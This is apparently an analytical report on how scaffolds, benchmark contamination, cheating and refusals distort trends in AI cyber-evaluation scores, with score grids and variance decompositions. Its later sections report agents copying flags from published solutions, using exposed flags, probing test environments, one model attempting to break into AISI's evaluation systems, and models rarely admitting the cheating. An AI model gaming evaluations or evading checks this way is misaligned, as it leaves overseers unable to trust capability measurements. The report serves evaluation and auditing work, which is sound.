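A scaffold can favor some models over others even when every model uses the same one. The original InterCode-CTF loop made GPT-4o look weaker than the older GPT-4, but the bias can also favor newer models. Dhakal and colleagues warn that Codex may have done best in their comparison because OpenAI designed it around its own models, and every model they tested was from OpenAI. They used a 2026 version of Codex throughout. If OpenAI had adjusted that version to suit GPT-5.5, GPT-5 would have been at a disadvantage,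 and the 25-point gain would overstate the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Developers can also train a model to work in a particular scaffold. The gain from such training counts as a model effect, because the weights have changed, but part of it may disappear in another scaffold. Such training may be one reason Claude Opus 5 finished more mathematical tasks in Claude Code than in a common scaffold. One could check whether GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5 depends on Codex by running GPT-5.5 in OpenCode and Pi too. If it beat GPT-5 by about as much in those scaffolds, its fit with Codex could not explain much of the gain.

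A good fit between model and agent doesn't always decide the result. In the Cybench comparison, alias2-mini solved twice as many tasks in Claude Code and Codex as in CAI, although other companies had built those two agents for their own models. CAI's tighter limits probably contributed to the gap, but the mismatch clearly didn't prevent alias2-mini from doing well in the other two.

Models that testers haven't tuned for are the most likely to be underestimated. AISI ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. However, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI acknowledges it hadn't tuned the open-weight models for the tests and may have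 slightly underestimated them, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter than four months.

One alternative is to let each model use the scaffold that suits it best. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate from the strongest scaffold on its hardest set of challenges. Irregular also found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so it did not credit the newer model with a new level of ability there.

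Reporting each model's score in its best scaffold reduces the penalty for a poor fit, but it partly brings back the problem of comparing two passes to one, because a model tested in six scaffolds has an advantage over one tested in two. Every model needs the same list of scaffolds and the same number of attempts in each. Publishing all the scores, as in Deng and colleagues' grid, also lets readers see whether a newer model leads in every scaffold or only in the one that suits it.

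## Testing each model with each scaffold and dividing the gain

A scaffold that adds 12 points to one model's score may add only 3 to another's. To measure such differences, testers have to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The results also let them divide a rise in scores between model and scaffold when both have changed, though the split can depend on the method they use.

### Two models and two scaffolds

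Suppose testers have an old and a new model, an old and a new scaffold, and a score for each of the four pairings, with the same budget and tasks throughout. Then

model effect = (new model, old scaffold) − (old model, old scaffold)

scaffold effect = (old model, new scaffold) − (old model, old scaffold)

interaction = (new model, new scaffold) − (new model, old scaffold) − (old model, new scaffold) + (old model, old scaffold)

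Adding the three lines cancels the mixed pairings and leaves the joint change, from the old model in the old scaffold to the new model in the new one. The interaction is zero when the new scaffold adds the same number of points to both models.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) evaluates five penetration-testing systems with four models on the XBOW web-security challenges. PentestGPT keeps a written tree of tasks, AutoPT moves through fixed stages, and PentestAgent and VulnBot divide the work among several agents. Cochise specializes in corporate Windows networks. The scores are percentages of challenges solved, from the best of three trials.

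| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 | 36.0 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 | 35.0 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 | 42.8 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 | 43.5 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 | 38.8 |
| Average | 32.4 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 39.2 |

A trend line that starts with PentestGPT running GPT-4o (27%) and ends with VulnBot running GPT-5 (45%) would show a rise of 18 points. If we change the model first, PentestGPT goes from 27% to 42%, so the model gets credit for 15 points and the switch to the VulnBot scaffold for the other 3. If we change the scaffold first, GPT-4o goes from 27% to 39%, so the scaffold gets credit for 12 points and the switch to GPT-5 for the other 6.

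Both calculations are correct. The interaction is 45 − 42 − 39 + 27 = −9, and each calculation subtracts all 9 points from the gain of whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally and credits the model with 10.5 points and the scaffold with 7.5.

The average is a reasonable headline figure, but it doesn't show that either change alone would have produced most of the rise. Changing the scaffold first gives a better measure of how much early tests under-elicited the old model, because GPT-4o could already reach 39% in VulnBot. The 15 points are the relevant figure for deciding whether to upgrade the model in an existing PentestGPT installation.

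When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT documentation for the tools it was missing, its score rose from 27% to 38%. This simpler fix helped almost as much as switching to VulnBot, so VulnBot's advantage with GPT-4o may have come largely from basic help with tools, which GPT-5 needed less.

Chance could also explain much of the interaction. The grid contains 60 two-by-two comparisons, and none has an interaction larger than 9 points in either direction. In a later test, repeated trials of the same agent had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If each of the four scores in a comparison has that much noise, the interaction has a standard error of about 4 points, and the largest of 60 could easily reach 9 by chance. A different scaffold change, from PentestGPT to PentestAgent, has an interaction of exactly zero. The scaffold adds 7 points with either model and GPT-5 adds 15 in either scaffold,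 so the order of the changes doesn't affect how the gain is divided.

### Dividing the variation in all twenty scores

A larger grid reduces the dependence on any one pair. In a two-way analysis, each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model deviation + scaffold deviation + remainder

The overall average is 39.2. GPT-4o's average is 6.8 points below that and PentestGPT's is 3.2 points below it, so the predicted score for PentestGPT with GPT-4o is 29.2. The actual score is 27, which leaves a remainder of −2.2.

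Squaring each deviation and adding up the squares over all 20 cells gives a total variation of 637. The models account for 361 of this (about 57%), the systems for 237 (about 37%), and the remainders, which reflect interaction and noise, for 39 (about 6%).

The published grid has only one score per cell, so it can't separate interaction from noise. The remainders are about as large as ordinary variation between trials, so there may be little real interaction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided this problem by running five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, which allowed it to measure the variation between repeated runs directly. It found that scaffolds and interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

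The model's 57% share depends on how much the chosen models differ from one another and how much the chosen systems differ, so it is not the model's share of hacking ability in general. GPT-4o is much weaker than the other three models. Without it, the model's share falls to 23% and the system's rises to 71%, even though the other models' scores stay the same.

Adding one scaffold to the comparison can change the split even more. Deng and colleagues also built PentestGPT V2, the specialized system that scored slightly above plain Codex with GPT-5.2. They compared it with four of the older systems, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. If we count these as six models and leave out PentestGPT V2, the model accounts for 64% of the variation and the system for 35%. With PentestGPT V2 included, the model accounts for 12% and the system for 88%.

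### Closely matched models on coding tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, designed a grid in which the scaffold mattered more than the model. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold condensed old history and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

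| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of each model's scores across scaffolds averaged 18.48. The variance of each scaffold's scores across models averaged 2.37. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

This ratio isn't a pure comparison of the two effects. Wang and colleagues show that, in a grid of N cells with one averaged score in each,

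average scaffold variance = (scaffold squares + interaction squares) / N

average model variance = (model squares + interaction squares) / N

The interaction is included in both lines, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Without the interaction, the scaffold sum of squares in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid is about 30 times the model sum of squares.

Such a result was likely because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with almost the same score on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which left little variance between models to find. They limit their thesis to models of comparable ability working on long tasks, and they don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere. They also acknowledge that leaderboard scores are a poor test of comparability because the scores depend on scaffolds too.

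The scaffolds differed by design, and the minimal one lacked basic features that a serious tester would probably add. Excluding the minimal scaffold lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3, so scaffolds still matter more than models, but by a much smaller margin.

Their evidence that the scaffold changes which model ranks highest is weaker. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models in two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts, and those models were tied in the first of the two runs.

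In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer reversal with newer models. They tested five models in four shared scaffolds on three benchmarks, including 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of these and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Switching from OpenHands to PI therefore lowered Claude's success rate by 27 percentage points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11.

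Yet the two-way analysis of that Terminal-Bench grid attributes only 2% of the variation to the scaffold. Each scaffold's effect is averaged over all five models, so PI's benefit to GPT-6 Astra offsets part of its harm to Claude. *When Agents Fail (2026)* warns about this kind of cancellation. The interaction between model and scaffold, together with noise, accounts for 10% of the variation, and most of the rest comes from the large gap between the best and worst models. If only Claude and GPT-6 Astra are compared, interaction and noise become the largest part, at 46%.

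| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, five systems, four models | 57% | 37% | 6% | 0.7 |
| The same without GPT-4o | 23% | 71% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Deng and colleagues, newer models, four older systems | 64% | 35% | 1% | 0.6 |
| The same with PentestGPT V2 added | 12% | 88% | 1% | 7.3 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, coding | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |
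| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, shared scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.1 |

A CTF trend line usually joins models released years apart, so neither the 7.8 nor its 88% scaffold share can be applied to it. To divide a particular rise, testers need to run both the old and new models with both the old and new scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend this two-by-two design as a minimum.

Even testing every model with every scaffold may not equalize budgets. Li and colleagues gave every pairing the same time limit on Terminal-Bench 4, but GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

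### The claim that scaffolds matter less as models improve

If scaffold effects shrink with each generation of models, under-elicitation should distort recent scores less than old ones. Deng and colleagues argue that existing scaffolds do help less over time, because they compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summaries of earlier history compensate for a short memory, separate agents with narrow roles for trouble following long instructions, and retrieved manuals for poor knowledge of security tools.

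Their main evidence for convergence is that the gap between the best and worst systems on XBOW narrowed from 12 points with GPT-4o (27% to 39%) to 9 with GPT-5 (40% to 49%). They divide each gap by the lowest score and report a fall from 44% to 22.5%. By that measure the gap shrinks by about half, compared with a quarter in percentage points.

| Measure of the gap between systems | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Reduction |
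|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| Relative to the lowest solve rate | 44% | 22.5% | 49% |
| Share of the worst system's failures that the best avoids | 16% | 15% | 9% |
| Log-odds | 0.55 | 0.37 | 33% |

A gap expressed as a percentage of the lowest score shrinks when all the scores rise by the same amount. If GPT-5 had added 13 points to every system, the gap would still be 12 points, but the percentage would have fallen from 44% to 30%. The systems hardly converged when measured by failures. The 3-point change is also small enough to be luck, given the variation between trials.

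The gap didn't keep narrowing, either. Among the four older systems that Deng and colleagues retested, it was between 8 and 11 points in all six settings with newer models. On their benchmark of 13 vulnerable machines, they report that the gap fell from two machines with GPT-4o to one with GPT-5, but this excludes Cochise, which broke into only four machines with GPT-5 while the others broke into seven or eight. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

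Results on SWE-bench Verified seem to show stronger convergence across scaffolds. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected public scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% in openly available scaffolds.

But the lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet score came from an early version of the SWE-agent scaffold, which isn't among the scaffolds listed for the Opus models. Without that result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's spread is 4.6 points, about the same as for the Opus models. The apparent convergence may therefore mean only that people stopped publishing results from a poor scaffold. Guo and colleagues also caution that these scores don't come from a controlled experiment.

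*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides better support, from a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. Four models were each tested with a minimal prompt and with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions connect. The detailed prompt raised the severity-weighted total of confirmed findings by 86% for the small model Gemma 4 31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer 2.5, and only 2% for GPT-5.5.

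These gains are also relative, but the difference between them is too large for that to matter much. GPT-5.5 would have needed a starting total 43 times Gemma's for its 2% gain to equal Gemma's in absolute terms. GPT-5.5 probably still had vulnerabilities left to find, because no model found more than about 60% of the known ones in two runs. However, the test covered only one codebase and mainly changed the information that the models received. A strong model may be able to work out a program's structure without help but still perform worse when a scaffold handles its commands badly.

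### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models depend less on their scaffold, and registered that prediction before collecting data to test it. GAIA is a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models three times on each of 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions.

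The models worked in three scaffolds. One was a plain ReAct loop. Another split the task among a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back for more work. The third had the model write a complete plan, then start fresh and carry it out.

| Gap between best and worst scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, excluding runs hit by a software error | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
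| Level 2, excluding runs hit by a software error | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |
| Level 2, counting those runs as failures | 20 points | 10 points | 14 points |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank as the models became more capable, as predicted, but on the harder ones it didn't. Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. It gained more from that switch than Sonnet or Haiku did, whichever way the affected runs are counted.

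The size of the gain is uncertain because the software error ended about one in six of Opus's Level 2 runs with the planner, actor and rater, but none of its ReAct runs. The gain would be 14 points if Opus had failed all the affected questions, and 31 points if it had answered them all correctly.

A bigger problem is that the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser that the other two lacked, but no text editor or direct search tool. Starace notes that comparisons with ReAct therefore combine the effects of the tools and the loop.

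The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and comparing only those gives a different result. On Level 2, excluding the affected runs, they differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. This is the cleanest comparison, and it supports the original prediction within Anthropic's family. But the two scaffolds still differed by 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, another leading model. The GAIA results show that a strong model can gain a lot from a better overall setup, but they are weak evidence that it gains more from a better way of organizing its work.

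A ceiling effect could explain some of the convergence on Level 1, where Opus already scored 83% with ReAct. A scaffold that doubles every model's odds of success would raise one model from 30% to 46%, a gain of 16 points, but another from 90% to 95%, a gain of only 5. The two gains are equal in log-odds. When the newest models score above 90% on a benchmark, percentage-point differences can't show whether scaffolds still have large effects, unless some scaffold lowers a strong model's score well below the ceiling.

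### Large effects with recent models

Some scaffolds do lower strong models' scores that much. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to reproduce published research results by running the original code. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold doesn't hold back every strong model.

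A likely reason, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. It often did this after giving up on the original code, and in those cases the answer was right only about half the time.

Li and colleagues found similar mismatches. These involve small engineering details that determine whether a model gets a chance to correct itself. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the rest of a run. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own limits and does well in PI. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

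On Terminal-Bench 4, the scaffold mattered least for the weakest model. Across the four shared scaffolds, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 solved between 19 and 36. A scaffold can add little when the model can do almost none of the tasks. On TUA-Bench, which has more general terminal tasks, Claude's score varied by only 7 points across the same four scaffolds. The scaffold's effect therefore seems to depend more on how difficult the tasks are for the model than on when the model was released.

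Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scaffold effects should last because a model can act only on what the scaffold passes to it. Even a very capable model can't respond to an error message it never receives. This argument is convincing for failures like PI's blocked commands, but it doesn't imply that every planning step or extra agent will remain useful. The researchers also point out that developers have kept redesigning scaffolds as models improved, rather than removing them. This is weak evidence, since companies might do so for safety, cost or convenience.

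The results for PentestGPT V2 also complicate Deng and colleagues' argument. It scored 24 to 31 points above the best older system in every setting with the newer models. They attribute its lasting value to better planning, which they expect to matter even as models improve. But when they built the system up one part at a time on XBOW with GPT-5.2, the tool layer added the most (14 points), followed by the planning method (9) and the memory (8). The tool layer includes retrieved manuals, which they expected better models to make unnecessary.

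The older systems may have limited the new models' scores. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, Deng and colleagues' basic setup of a shell and a simple prompt scored 54%, higher than PentestGPT and AutoPT. Plain Codex reached about 80% with GPT-5.2 in Dhakal and colleagues' tests, though with a different budget and some repaired targets, while the best of the four older systems reached 61%. Rerunning new models in a specialized scaffold from 2024 could therefore understate progress, as the original InterCode-CTF loop did with GPT-4o.

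## Discounting flags obtained without solving the challenge

All the comparisons so far count a correct flag as a success, but an agent can submit one without solving the challenge. It may have memorized the flag in training, found a published solution online, or come across the flag in a part of the test environment where it shouldn't have been. Such flags can make a scaffold or a model look better than it is.

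### Gains from search tools and newer training data

Most CTF benchmarks reuse challenges from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) let an agent look for these solutions by adding a web-search tool to D-CIPHER, in which a planner directs an executor. On 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, the agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The models and tasks stayed the same, so a reader would normally attribute the gain of more than 11 points to the scaffold.

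With three models, those rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published solution. Some of these attempts may have failed or involved tasks the agent would have solved anyway, but there were enough to account for all 62 extra solves.

The prompt required the agent to begin with a web search, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents look up answers unprompted. Lee and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that human competitors search the web too, but during a competition nobody has published the solutions yet. Running the same agent in live competitions would have shown how much search helps when the solutions aren't online, but the team entered only agents without the search tool.

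As with the XBOW challenges, a newer model may also have seen the solutions in training. Suppose two equally skilled models can each solve 40 of 100 old challenges, and the newer one has also memorized solutions to 12 of the other 60. With the same scaffold and budget, the newer model would score 12 points higher, and the difference would look like a model effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from general benchmarks, but it didn't examine CTFs.

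Comparing a task's publication date with a model's training cutoff is a partial check for contamination. *PentestEval* (2025) separates vulnerabilities made public before a model's training cutoff from later or undisclosed ones. When comparing two models, tasks published between their cutoffs are the most informative, since only the newer model could have trained on the solutions. If the newer model's lead is much larger on these tasks than on tasks published after both cutoffs, contamination is a likely cause.

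### An audit of 22 models on Cybench

Kouremetis ran 22 models in the same scaffold on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. The agents had a shell, Python and web tools, with at most 30 minutes per run. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or solution.
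- The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

The team audited all 1,518 runs. An AI judge read each one, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. One model ended most of its runs under the standard prompt without doing anything, so the team excluded those 23 runs from the results.

| Prompt | Runs | Correct flags | Of these, with cheating | Solve rate | Clean solve rate |
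|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of the correct flags came from runs with cheating. Removing them lowers the average from 41.5% to 26.1%.

However, 26.1% probably underestimates what the models could do, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to solve the challenge itself. Under the severe prompt, the models produced 174 clean solves, compared with 132 under the baseline prompt in the same number of runs. If we use the severe prompt's 34.4% as the estimate of the models' ability to solve challenges without cheating, cheating inflated the baseline score by about 7 points instead of 15.

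Subtracting flags obtained by cheating can produce a misleading trend, as Claude Opus 4.8's results show. Under the baseline prompt, it submitted 19 correct flags, but 11 involved cheating, which leaves 8 clean solves. Under the standard prompt, it solved 20 tasks, all without cheating. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had 15 clean solves under the baseline prompt and 12 under the standard one. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, clean solves therefore fell by 7 under the baseline prompt but rose by 8 under the standard prompt. Both changes are larger than the difference of about four tasks that Kouremetis estimates can arise by chance between two runs of the same model. It is better to prevent agents from cheating and rerun them than to subtract the cheated flags afterwards.

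The full discount is justified for some tasks. Under the baseline prompt, models submitted 40 correct flags for five of the 23 tasks without solving any of the five cleanly. Those 40 were about half of all the cheated flags. Under the stricter prompts, models solved two of the five cleanly several times. The other three had only one clean solve between them in 129 runs.

The 37.1% also depends on a strict definition of cheating. A search for a published solution counts even if it returns nothing, so some of the 78 flags may have come from solving the challenge.

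Kouremetis found no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI had audited their published cyber results for cheating, including Anthropic's near-100% score for Opus 4.6 on Cybench. The lack of a reported audit doesn't show that the flags were unearned. Opus 4.6 didn't need published solutions for most of the 23 tasks, since it cleanly solved 17 of them under the severe prompt with a single attempt at each.

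### Why earlier audits found 0.3% and 3.4%

A November 2025 audit by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models solved the challenge by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. According to Kouremetis, a later study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

The 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the 3.4% and 37.1% are shares of successful runs. The 78 cheated flags amount to 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's 0.3%.

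Part of the remaining gap arises because the audits counted different things. CAISI counted only cases where a person had confirmed that the model succeeded by cheating. Stein, Brown and colleagues counted confirmed use of published solutions or tampering with tests, while Kouremetis also counted searches that found nothing and attempts to probe the test environment.

The models and tools differed too. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by its predecessor, o3. It found none by the other models in its logs, which included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through a shell or Python, while Kouremetis's agents had a dedicated search tool. The four cases also suggest another source of false model gains. If newer models are better at finding answers online, internet access will raise their scores more than those of older models.

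Kouremetis suggests that other testers' default prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't fit the CAISI audit, because CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompt hadn't told models not to look up flags. The newer models, the search tool and the broader definition are more likely explanations for that gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since found that all five models it examined attempted to cheat. They did so in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute's tasks came with rules, so the closest comparison is with the standard and severe prompts on Cybench. Models attempted to cheat in 18.6% of runs under the standard prompt and 8.5% under the severe one.

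AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and Kouremetis found none either. A newer model's score therefore doesn't automatically need a larger discount. AISI also reviews runs by hand before publishing capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in the published results.

### Old challenges against live competitions

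If contamination inflates scores, agents should do worse on unpublished challenges. Lee and colleagues built a system that lets several agents enter a live competition as one team. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely disturb the rankings. They entered two agents, each with three models, in five competitions in July and August 2025, making three attempts per challenge at about $3 per attempt.

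The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. All six combinations of agent and model scored at least twice as high on the old challenges.

The live challenges may simply have been harder. To check this, Lee and colleagues used the weights the website CTFtime gives competitions, based on participation, results and votes. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the older ones 31.6, which the researchers consider broadly comparable.

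But the weights behind that average varied widely, from 69 for UIUCTF and 55 for SekaiCTF to about 25 for the other three live competitions. The reported percentages imply 176 live challenges in total, of which UIUCTF and SekaiCTF supplied 68. If the agents had no chance on those 68 but did as well on the other 108 as on NYU CTF Bench, they would have scored 8.9% overall, 2.6 points above the actual result. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so difficulty and chance could together explain the whole gap between the live and NYU CTF Bench results. Assuming no chance on the 68 is extreme, but competition weights are too rough a measure of difficulty to rule it out.

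Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress memory directly by giving D-CIPHER an extra instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solves on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that many of the original solves relied on remembered solutions.

The instruction could also have suppressed legitimate knowledge, because a model might interpret "any pre-trained knowledge" to include general facts about encryption or web servers, which every solver needs. It might still have let some memorized solutions through, because a model can't erase a solution on request and may not identify an idea as coming from one.

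One control would be to give the same instruction on live challenges, where there are no solutions to remember. If solves fell by a similar share there, the instruction would be suppressing real skill. However, D-CIPHER solved only 19 live challenges in total with these two models, so a proportional fall would be five or six solves, which could easily be chance. The control would need many more challenges or stronger models.

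Lee and colleagues call their evidence for contamination suggestive. Their evidence for web search is much stronger, because the logs show the agent copying flags.

### What the records of runs support

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examines how each flag first appeared when D-CIPHER was run with six recent models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The paper's auditing system, CTF-Abacus, labels each step of a run and counts a solve as genuine if the agent attacked the target before the flag appeared and the flag came from the target.

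| Benchmark | Runs that recovered the flag | Share of recovered flags that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

These figures are medians over the six models. Of all 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed a demonstrated attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its written reasoning and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Security researchers who rechecked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts where the system had found no demonstrated attack.

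The genuine share probably understates how many flags were earned on easy benchmarks. In some InterCode-CTF challenges, the intended solution is to find readable text in a file, which can look the same as stumbling on an exposed flag. According to the study, even a human reviewer can't always distinguish the two.

Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed directly in the environment, and only 17 came from recall or outside lookup. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, by contrast, 161 of 167 cases of cheating involved web searches. The search tool probably explains much of this difference. Blocking the internet would have prevented most of the cheating in Kouremetis's runs, but very few of the unsupported flags in the other study.

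Both studies raise doubts about the same Cybench task, a cryptography challenge called Robust CBC. In the trace study, all six models recovered its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. Counting only flags would have credited all six with solving the task. In Kouremetis's tests, no model solved it cleanly under any of the three prompts.

Requiring a demonstrated attack lowered all six models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. The drop varied more by benchmark, from 11 points on CTFTiny to 30 on InterCode-CTF. Comparisons of these models on one benchmark therefore need less correction than comparisons across benchmarks, though close rankings can still change. All six models are recent, so the study doesn't show how many flags the older models at the start of a trend obtained by solving the challenge.

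### Refusals

Refusals cause the opposite error by lowering a score for reasons other than skill. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. After the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol scored 87.2% in a new run.

This was not a controlled test, so other things may have changed between the runs, and all three GPT-5.6 models scored lower in the second round on a separate benchmark of defensive work. Even so, the refusals leave little doubt that Sol's first score is nearly useless as a measure of its hacking ability.

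Leaving out the refused attempts might seem the obvious correction. The fourth column below shows the result.

| Model | Attempts refused, of 117 | Score with refusals as failures | Score without refused attempts | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% | 72.6% |

The corrected scores are probably too high. Sol's 100% comes from only 11 attempts, and models may refuse some kinds of task more often than others. An attempt counted as a refusal only if it also failed, so dropping refusals removes only failures, which also biases the scores upward. All three models scored lower after verification than this correction suggests, although some of the later failures may also have been refusals.

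Refusal counts can also miss part of the effect of safety training if a model keeps working but less effectively. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared official models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less. The official Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of security runs and the modified version in 14.0%, with no refusals by either. But the modified Gemma also did better on ordinary coding tasks, and the official Qwen2.5-Coder did better on security than its modified version. The modifications may have changed more than the models' willingness to help, so the Gemma gap can't be attributed to hidden refusals.

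Testers with special access can avoid much of the problem by switching off the developers' filters, as AISI does for some tests. But if the goal is to measure what an ordinary customer could do with the product, the score should reflect the filters and refusals.

### A procedure for testers

To compare two models or two scaffolds, testers should apply the same checks to both:

1. **Plant a fresh flag for every run.** Dhakal and colleagues did this on the XBOW challenges, though it doesn't stop a model from remembering the method. Testers should also remove any stray copies of the flag and confirm that the intended solution works. In one AISI test, a model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems after a setup error had made the task impossible.

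2. **Close off the open internet.** CAISI now allows software installation and a list of approved sites in its cyber tests, because agents also use the web for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. AISI sometimes leaves the internet open to match what a real attacker would have. Scores from such tests depend more heavily on the audit.

3. **State the rules and audit every run.** Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough, since the models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder, so auditors have to check its actions. Simple keyword searches don't work either. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, one flagged 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries but also 28.2% of the supported ones. Testers should publish the solve rate with and without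 cheated flags, then rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut closed.

4. **Include unreleased tasks.** Both the old and the new model should attempt them in the same scaffold. If the new model's lead shrinks sharply compared with public tasks of similar difficulty, part of its lead on the public tasks probably came from contamination.

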